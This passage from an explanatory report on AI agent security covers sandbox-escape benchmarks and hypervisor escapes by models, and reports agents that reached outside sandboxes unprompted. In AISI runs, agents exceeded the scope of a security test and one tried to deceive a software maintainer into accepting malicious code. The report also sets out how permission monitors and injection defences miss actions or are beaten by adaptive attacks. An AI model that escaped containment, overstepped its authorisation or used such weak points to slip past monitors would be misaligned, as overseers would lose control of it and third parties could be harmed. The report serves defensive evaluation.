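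Pillar has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because its product addresses the gap the study describes by recording what an agent has written and which program outside the sandbox later read it. The individual findings are still credible, since other companies issued patches and OpenAI paid a reward for one of them. The broader claim, that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place", goes too far. The sandboxes still blocked many direct routes, and an agent that works on a disposable copy of the project in a separate machine has far fewer host programs to influence. The study also reports no attack success rates, so it shows that the routes existed but not how often planted text would lead a model to use them.

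### Breaking out of the isolation itself

A container or virtual machine can also fail to confine what runs inside it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models exploit such failures. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. In each task, the model controls a command line inside a container and has to read a file stored outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside another sandbox.

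The researchers deliberately put a known type of weakness in every task. Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs a single container, and six the kernel. The researchers tell the model to escape but not which weakness is present, and no monitor checks for escape attempts.

An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour and mostly reproduce common configuration mistakes. The largest models usually solved them. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5 in this first round. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

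Models succeeded steadily more often as the researchers let them process more text, and many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford many attempts. The scores depend on whether a model keeps trying as well as on its skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs and the older GPT-5 in 50%, but GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failed runs and often stopped to ask about authorisation. A model with a low score may therefore be able to succeed more often with a different prompt.

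The first results were out of date within about two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget forty times as large, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed runs, it had crashed the sandbox while attacking it. Assuming it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, its success rate was about 84%. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed roughly twice as often. Stronger models have appeared since, but the benchmark can't measure how much better they are because Mythos Preview already solved every task.

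The results mean that a capable model will probably find an ordinary mistake or an unpatched flaw if it looks for one, not that it can escape from any container, because each task includes a planted flaw. During development, models also found four unplanned ways out that the researchers had left by mistake. Two relied on default login details in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume that plain Docker isolation is insufficient, citing guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that treats a hypervisor as the minimum.

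Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) casts doubt on that minimum as well. An engineer at the security company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, access to an ordinary Linux virtual machine and told it to break out. The model first tried a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and the host computer locked up. After the engineer installed the available updates, the model escaped by using flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached that version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code. Over about 12 hours, the model found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again.

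Trail of Bits counts three escapes, though the first attempt ended in a crash without retrieving the target file. The conditions also favoured the model, which started outside the virtual machine and had an engineer to reboot the host whenever it locked up. In an ordinary deployment, a crash would end the attempt and attract attention, which is why Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures. The result is still striking because one engineer, with little prompting, got a model to find new flaws in such widely used software.

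The same model attacked Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, and crashed the host again but didn't escape. Trail of Bits thinks the model might have escaped with more time. The company recommends isolation software with few features, fast updates, limits on how long an agent can run and a fresh environment for each use. Schneier (2026) goes too far in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, which introduces the experiment by saying that containment by virtual machine won't work. Firecracker is also a virtual machine system, and the model didn't escape from it during the test.

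For most companies worried about injected instructions, the attacks in these experiments are a less urgent problem than approved routes and executable configuration. Uploading a file to an approved site takes one tool call, whereas an attacker trying to break a hypervisor through someone else's agent would have to keep the agent working for hours, with a model skilled enough to succeed and safeguards that didn't stop it.

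### What agents do when a way out exists

Models in the benchmark are told to escape, so the results can't show whether they would do so during ordinary work. Unprompted escapes also matter for injection, because an attacker who controls an agent can use any gap the agent uses on its own initiative.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), the evaluation had more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 flawed sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines, all enclosed in a hardened outer sandbox. Some tasks stressed urgency or encouraged the model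 to search, but none asked it to leave the sandbox or gave it permission to use what was outside.

Anthropic separately counted how often a model went on to use outside resources without reasonable authorisation. According to 杨, this happened in 25.8% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models behave better, though it thinks training on examples with clear boundaries may have contributed.

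Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and turned on auto mode, the monitor described earlier. With all three measures, the rate of unauthorised use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that these rates don't carry over to real use and that the measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox. In these scenarios the model was trying to finish its user's task, but a compromised agent also has an attacker's text in its context, and that text may contradict the instruction to stop.

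In AISI's study of unauthorised action on the live internet, the network was open by design. The first section described nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of a security test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the full exercise of 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

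AISI says no agent escaped, or tried to escape, the virtual machines that separated the agents from the rest of its systems. But it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous activity and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some tasks were also faulty and appeared impossible to solve within the rules. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, 2026, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't flag them until July 28, when it detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now building monitors that run during evaluations, along with finer controls on network access.

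*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation, found that asking the model whether an action would hurt anyone is an unreliable safeguard. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

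A sandbox can also be connected to the internet without anyone realising. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments, which an outside partner had built. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because the search had overlooked some transcripts with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. These searches could find the problem only after the agents had acted.

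### Does mature isolation software hold?

Anthropic argues in its May 2026 article on containment that well-tested components such as hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up in all its products, while the parts it built around them failed. It therefore advises developers to be wary of custom components.

Much of the evidence supports this. The Cowork files left through Anthropic's own proxy, and the hooks ran because of the order of Claude Code's startup steps. In the Antigravity case, Apple's sandbox enforced the profile it received, but the profile was too permissive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review of recent internal evaluations inside the company's sandbox tooling. The review found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though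 none compromised systems outside the sandbox.

This record is biased, however, because it includes only the failures people have found, and configuration mistakes are easier to find than hypervisor flaws. The balance may change as models get better at finding hypervisor flaws. Trail of Bits' experiment came three months after the article and used software that was mature by normal standards. Anthropic seems to have taken the possibility of such a change seriously, since it has moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation and begun using its unreleased models to attack its virtualisation software.

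In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package proxy that was their only permitted way out. The proxy was an established commercial product, so avoiding custom code wouldn't have prevented the breach. But its main purpose was to supply software packages, not to contain a hostile program.

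People disagree about how to respond to such incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community has largely treated them as a crisis of alignment, meaning a failure to give models the right goals, and look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Siren gives the alignment side some support, since training and instructions sharply reduced bad behaviour even though the sandboxes remained flawed. AISI's conclusion that containment shouldn't rely on a model deciding to leave the boundary alone favours the cybersecurity side. For injected instructions, AISI's principle is the safer one to build on, because the attacker is trying to change what the model decides.

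Anthropic's advice therefore needs amending, because a component's age and reputation are less informative than how much code the agent can reach and how quickly flaws in that code get fixed. The virtual machine that Trail of Bits tested depended on a networking library that the engineer hadn't known was there, and flaws in that library contributed to both completed escapes. A small component built for isolation is a better choice than a large, familiar one with many features, and either is better than a newly written proxy.

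### Questions for a vendor

Cohen and colleagues advise buyers to ask whether a product has a sandbox and also what surrounds it. The table adapts some of their questions and adds others based on the failures above.

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agent do at each approved destination, and with whose account? | A list of domain names |
| What does the product read or run before the user trusts a project? | "Only the project's settings" |
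| Which files can the agent write that another program will later run? | "It can write only in the project folder" |
| Which background programs on the computer can the agent contact? | "The sandbox covers the agent's own process" |
| Which commands skip approval, and how does the product recognise them? | A list of safe command names |
| What software does the isolation depend on, and how soon do fixes reach it? | "We use virtual machines" |
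| Who can grant an exception, and can the agent ask for one? | "Users stay in control" |
| What happens when an outside program runs a file that the agent wrote? | "We keep full logs" |

Most of these bad answers could be true. A vendor may be right that the agent writes only in the project folder, but three of the Cursor findings involved files in places the agent was allowed to write. A good answer would name the programs that read those files and explain what stops them from running the agent's changes.

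An assessor should test the answer wherever possible. The partner behind Anthropic's four incidents would presumably have said that its environment had no internet access. Before giving an agent any work, the assessor can try, from inside the sandbox, to connect to a harmless address that the rules should block and to read a dummy credentials file that should be out of reach. Both tests take a few minutes and are worth repeating after each update and each new exception, because these changes may open new routes out of the sandbox.

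If the vendor calls a known weakness hard to exploit, the assessor should ask what makes it hard and whether the customer can enforce that condition. In its rating, Google assumed that an attacker must first get a user to trust a hostile repository. A company whose developers work only on its own code might reasonably accept that risk, but one whose agents review contributions from the public shouldn't, because its agents meet the condition in every review.

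A clean record is weak evidence that a product is safe, because a product nobody has studied will have no findings. Four of Pillar's seven findings involved Cursor, but this may partly reflect where the researchers chose to look. It is more useful to ask the vendor how long it took to fix a past failure and whether it then searched the rest of the product for the same mistake. Anthropic's three startup faults looked similar, which suggests that a thorough search after the first report could have caught the others.

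## Setting up monitors on what the agent reads and does

A sandbox can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved site, but it can't check whether the user wanted a particular file uploaded to an approved one. A monitor can try to check this because it can take the user's request into account.

A monitor on incoming text has to recognise an attack, while a monitor on proposed actions has to recognise missing permission.

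A tool built for one of these jobs can do badly at the other. *Parallax* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier trained on injection text also judged an agent's actions. The system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks by labelling ordinary file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as injections with complete confidence. When the system stopped using the classifier for those kinds of action, none of the 50 were blocked.

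### Scanning incoming text

The simplest scanner is a classifier that flags text resembling an instruction, but harmless text often resembles one too. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which a professor explains how to submit homework. Flagging it would be a false alarm, because a model asked to summarise the email would not try to submit anything.

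IntentGuard makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow before it answers. Ordinary software then matches each item to the part of the context it came from. If an item came from outside text, the system either asks the user to confirm it or removes the passage and runs the model again. On a web-browsing benchmark, this cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% for one open-weight model and from 72.6% to 10.9% for another. The method relies on the model listing its intentions faithfully. Users must also mark outside text as trusted when they want the agent to follow instructions in it, such as a to-do list in an email.

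Another approach is to pass less text to the agent. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method in which the model first specifies what data a tool call should return, including its format and limits. A separate step then extracts only the data that fits. If the agent needs an email address, it never receives the contact record's comments field or any instruction planted there.

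The body of an email can't be reduced in this way. For long text, Yu and colleagues show the passage to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they remove the words that triggered the call. The combined method kept average attack success below 1% on three models, but the attacks were fixed templates that nobody adapted to the defence. The method might also delete legitimate requests, such as a customer asking for a reply to a different address.

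Claude Code's scanner interferes less. A probe on Anthropic's servers checks tool results. If one looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. A false alarm does little harm because the agent still receives the text. But the agent can still follow the planted instruction despite the warning, so Claude Code also needs a monitor on actions.

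### One command through auto mode

That monitor is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks. Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test, and it proposes a command that installs the software packages listed in the project. The request is routine, but the command downloads code from the internet and may run some of it.

Claude Code first applies any rules that the developer or the company has written. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as a rule covering every Python command. Narrower allow rules stay in force, although Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that they can still allow a destructive option the rule's author didn't foresee. One setting prevents this by sending every shell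 command to the classifier, which adds some delay. In this example, no rule mentions installing packages.

The next check concerns the type of action. The agent can read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without review, because developers can inspect and undo edits through version control. An installation command isn't exempt from review, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a separate language model that works in two stages. The first stage is told to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, either "no" to let the action run or "yes" to send it to the second stage. The second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, to reason carefully, so the servers can reuse most of the computation from the first. It is slower, but most actions never reach it.

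In the example, the first stage might flag the installation because it runs downloaded code. The second stage checks the command against the blocking rules, then the exceptions, then the user's request. One default exception covers packages that the project already declares, so the command should run. The injection probe then scans the installer's output before the agent receives it.

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. A few are absolute, including the rule against sending private data to outside services, but a specific request overrides most of them. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but asking it to force-push this branch does. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the code-hosting addresses already configured for that folder. A company that uses other internal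 services has to list them, or the classifier may treat routine work as a data leak.

Anthropic doesn't let a project folder supply these lists and rules, since a stranger's repository could then add its own exceptions. Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". The classifier enforces such a limit only while the message remains in the transcript. Claude Code may remove the message when it condenses earlier text in a long session, so a written deny rule is more dependable.

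### What the monitor should read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes tool results and everything the agent has written to explain itself.

It removes tool results because they can contain an attacker's text, and the classifier usually doesn't need to read that text to detect that the user never asked for an action. It removes the agent's explanations because a mistaken or compromised agent may argue persuasively that the user has already agreed.

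Anthropic found that including both the explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Hiding tool results from the classifier also hides information it needs to judge some actions. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Deletions raise a similar problem. When the agent tries to delete a whole folder whose name appears only in earlier command output, Anthropic's classifier blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full path.

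Anthropic has also begun to restore selected facts to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved changes before a command that might discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can also attach their own notes to a tool result. This seems a sensible compromise, because the classifier gets a fact it needs without reading a whole web page or file.

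Giving a monitor more context doesn't always help. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission vague. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The Codex monitor could read shortened tool results and run its own queries, while the other two could not.

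| Monitor | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The monitor with the most information missed the most, but this doesn't rank the products reliably, because they used different models and each judged only its own agent's actions. In a controlled comparison, nine models judged the same 143 out-of-scope actions, and their combined miss rate was 58% without tool results and 62% with them. The main problem was that 132 of the actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results.

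When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, the miss rate fell to 9% without tool results and 2% with them. The difference was largest for job cancellations, where the models missed 60% without tool results and 4% with them. A monitor that receives only a job number can do little with a rule that the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs. Hiding tool results therefore does more harm when the user's limits are clear. The experiment didn't measure the benefit of hiding them, because the monitors' input contained no planted hostile text.

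A monitor that reads only commands is also unlikely to catch harm inside a program that a command starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which the user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the same command in both, but the projects' build instructions differ, so the command removes the build files in one project and deletes the source code in the other.

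A system called Caper runs each command in a copy of the environment that it can restore. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then sends a short report to a language model for approval. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9% when the harm was hidden inside a tool, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a broader benchmark. However, Caper has to keep the trial run off the network because a sent message can't be recalled. It also shows the approving model some text from files and tool results, which auto mode withholds, and Wu and colleagues didn't test attacks that exploit this. For a local command that runs an unfamiliar script, a trial run is still much better evidence of what the command will do than its name.

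### Work passed between agents

A coding agent can give part of its work to another agent, called a subagent, which receives its task where a user's request would normally appear. If the main agent has exceeded its instructions, every step the subagent takes may look authorised to a monitor that judges actions by the user's messages.

Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the original request is still available for comparison. It then checks each of the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, since a web page or file could have compromised the subagent. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still passes them to the main agent. This makes the last check weaker than the first, which can refuse the task. In newer versions, the classifier also reviews messages between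 agents before Claude Code delivers them.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. This makes false alarms tolerable, because an agent that can't upload a report to one service, for example, may save it locally and tell the user.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions again. Any permitted action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt.

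In an unattended run, nobody is there to approve an action. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a compromised agent more chances to do harm. Anyone who runs agents overnight should consider using Claude Code's hook for denied actions to alert a person or end the job.

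### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached and on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

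The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It correctly cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received, but it also wrongly cleared about 11% of the overreaching ones and 4% of the data thefts.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" to ask for a tidier pull request (a proposed change to shared code). If the agent decides to force-push, the classifier treats that general request as permission for a specific, destructive step. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same error. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

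The 17% figure is also very uncertain because it corresponds to only about 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The interval for the artificial thefts is narrower, about 4% to 7%, because the sample is larger, but a larger sample can't show whether artificial attempts resemble real ones.

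The results have limits beyond sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

Independent tests found far higher miss rates on vague requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, created the 128 tasks that Yang and colleagues later used, and ran them on the early version of auto mode. It let through 81.0% of all out-of-scope actions and 70.3% of those the classifier checked. The overall rate was higher partly because the classifier never checked edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. A team that keeps live operational files in a project folder should therefore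 require approval for changes to them. Ji and colleagues point out that their results don't contradict the 17%, because their tasks were ambiguous by design, but real requests are often ambiguous too.

Using a stronger model doesn't reliably reduce the number of missed actions. When Yang and colleagues sent the same decisions to larger models from each company, Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. Results also varied with the same model, which missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on different occasions.

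Stating the limits worked much better. When the request named whose files the agent could touch and in which environment, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Yang and colleagues took their statements of the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy developer's instructions are rarely as complete. Even so, a sentence about ownership and environment takes little time to write, and a team can put standing limits in the project's instructions.

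A monitor must also act on what it finds. After the limits were added, Codex often classed an action as unauthorised but approved it because the damage seemed small. In one run, it did this with 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised. A low risk rating shouldn't override a stated limit, because even a small change to someone else's files is unauthorised.

The March figures describe an older version of auto mode. The classifier now runs on a newer model by default and, in most sessions, scores an action's severity instead of writing an explanation. Anthropic also strengthened it after outside red-teaming, reducing misses on one set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In the company's later study, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than testers who were clicking through prompts, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes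 themselves.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

As with the support agent's monitor in the first section, most of auto mode's blocks can be mistakes even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose that 5 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous and that the March rates for real overreach apply. Together, the two stages would catch about 4 of the dangerous actions. They would also block 0.4% of the 9,995 harmless actions, or about 40, so about nine in ten of the roughly 44 blocks would be false.

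The first stage alone would catch between 4 and 5 dangerous actions but block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 of those false blocks but misses roughly one more dangerous action in every 20,000 actions. That trade-off is good for everyday programming, but where a single miss could destroy a production database, the operator should add a deny rule or require human approval.

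The result depends on how many actions are assumed to be dangerous. If 50 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 41, and about half of its blocks would be correct. Dangerous actions could be this common during an attack, so a burst of blocks in one session deserves more attention than the same number spread over a month.

The number of blocks is weak evidence of how well a monitor works. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would produce the same figure if each session had about 26 actions and none was dangerous. To find out which explanation is right, someone at the company would have to read a sample of the blocked actions and judge whether each was dangerous.

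### Judging an action by its cause

Auto mode checks whether the user authorised an action, whatever led the agent to propose it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to determine whether outside text caused the action. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system reruns the step with versions of the outside text rewritten to keep the facts but weaken anything that could direct the agent. If the agent still proposes much the same call, the user's request was probably enough to produce it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the system treats it as the product of an injection.

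The rerun uses the original history of actions so that the agent doesn't follow a different plan. The comparison ignores small differences in wording, because a model may phrase the same email in two ways.

No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard in tests on four models. The agents completed only about 3% fewer ordinary tasks but used roughly twice as many tokens. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. He et al. exclude cases where the user lets outside text fully determine the action, such as a request to complete whatever is on a list.

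Even in other cases, an agent often needs outside text to do what the user wants. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, imagine a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent has to look up Alice's account number, which influences the payment, but the user still chose the recipient. If planted text changes the recipient to Mallory, outside text has again influenced the payment, but the payment is no longer authorised.

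A test of whether AttriGuard could tell such cases apart used 24 matched sets of authorised and unauthorised actions. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AttriGuard's second check was stricter with unauthorised actions, but 57.5% of them passed the rerun test and so never reached the second check, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones.

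The method still has value despite these cases, which were built to be difficult. In live runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. Its signal is useful evidence of an attack but can't replace a check on permission. Auto mode has the opposite weakness with Alice's payment. Its classifier would have the user's request naming Alice but not the lookup result, so it couldn't confirm whose account number the agent had entered.

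## Testing monitors against attackers who adapt

Auto mode's March 2026 miss rates come from fixed sets of cases. A real attacker can change a blocked text and try again, so a monitor with a low miss rate on a fixed set may still miss many attacks in actual use.

Even rewording known attacks can make them much more successful. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking while reading text that may contain planted instructions. They kept each attack's goal, its position and the tool it misused, and changed only its delivery, to make it less conspicuous. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 54% against a monitor called TSGuard, from 15% to 33% against PIGuard, a classifier that scans incoming text, and from 6% to 21% against a model trained to resist injection. The researchers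 rewrote the attacks by hand to motivate their own defence, so the exact increases don't mean much. But they got these increases without inventing new goals or learning from failed attempts.

Training a model on a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a fixed set of attack templates. The success rate of fixed-template attacks fell from 13% to 5%, but an attacker that revised its text during the task still succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 41% before the training. Training the model against attackers that kept changing, and then on verified examples, cut the revising attacker's success rate to 0.2%. That comparison used the same trained attacker against every version of the model, so the 0.2% doesn't show how well an attacker trained against the finished version would do.

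The result of an adaptive test depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how much it learns from each one. These conditions were very different in the two largest studies of injection defences.

### Twelve defences against strong attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against injection and two against jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its developer's rules). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

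For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, some came from a language model that learned by trial and error, and others from an automated search. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

Four of the defences were detectors that scan text for injections. The automated search, which received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

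Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON treats it as the product of an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. AttriGuard, which also compares runs, did much better against an attacker with full knowledge, but its own designers carried out that test.

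People were the strongest attackers. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario. A monitor that passes an automated test may therefore still fail against a patient person.

These results are close to a worst case. The attackers had plenty of computing power and often received detailed feedback, and each defence was tested without a sandbox or a human approver. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn against using the figures to rank the defences. They still think detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

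### Ten defences against an ordinary attacker

Few attackers have those resources. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an automated test that assumes a weaker attacker, who can plant text where an agent will read it but doesn't know which defence is running or what the user has asked for. The attacker learns only how often the text worked. A language model uses the results so far to write a new version, and after six rounds the test keeps the best one. Each version's score counts successes across several users' requests, because someone who plants a fake hotel review can't choose who will ask an agent to read it.

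The ten defences belong to three classes. Two prompt-level defences add reminders or markers that tell the model not to follow instructions in outside text. Four filters remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. Four system-level defences restrict what the agent can do, whatever the text says:

- Progent uses a language model to write a permission policy from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces it.
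- DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and uses a language model to judge departures from the plan.
- CaMeL gives the planning model only the user's request. A separate model without tools reads the outside text, and fixed rules check where each part of a tool call came from.
- ROPE blocks a sensitive tool call if an important value in it, such as the recipient of a payment, came from outside text and not from the user.

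The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, an old model that follows planted instructions easily and so shows the differences between defences clearly.

| Defence | Class | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
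| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28% through when the attacker had six rounds to adapt. Two rounds were enough to reach 26%, and twelve raised the rate only to 31%. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

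In several rows, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written texts. A real attacker could reuse an old text that worked, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the risk. By that measure, all four system-level defences kept attack success below 9%, while the best filter let 15% of attacks succeed.

CaMeL was the most secure, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its tasks. Progent and ROPE look like better compromises in this table. But on a second, more open-ended benchmark, agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of their tasks, compared with 37% to 47% without a defence. Agents with ROPE remained more useful there, and attack success stayed below 3%. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test would help.

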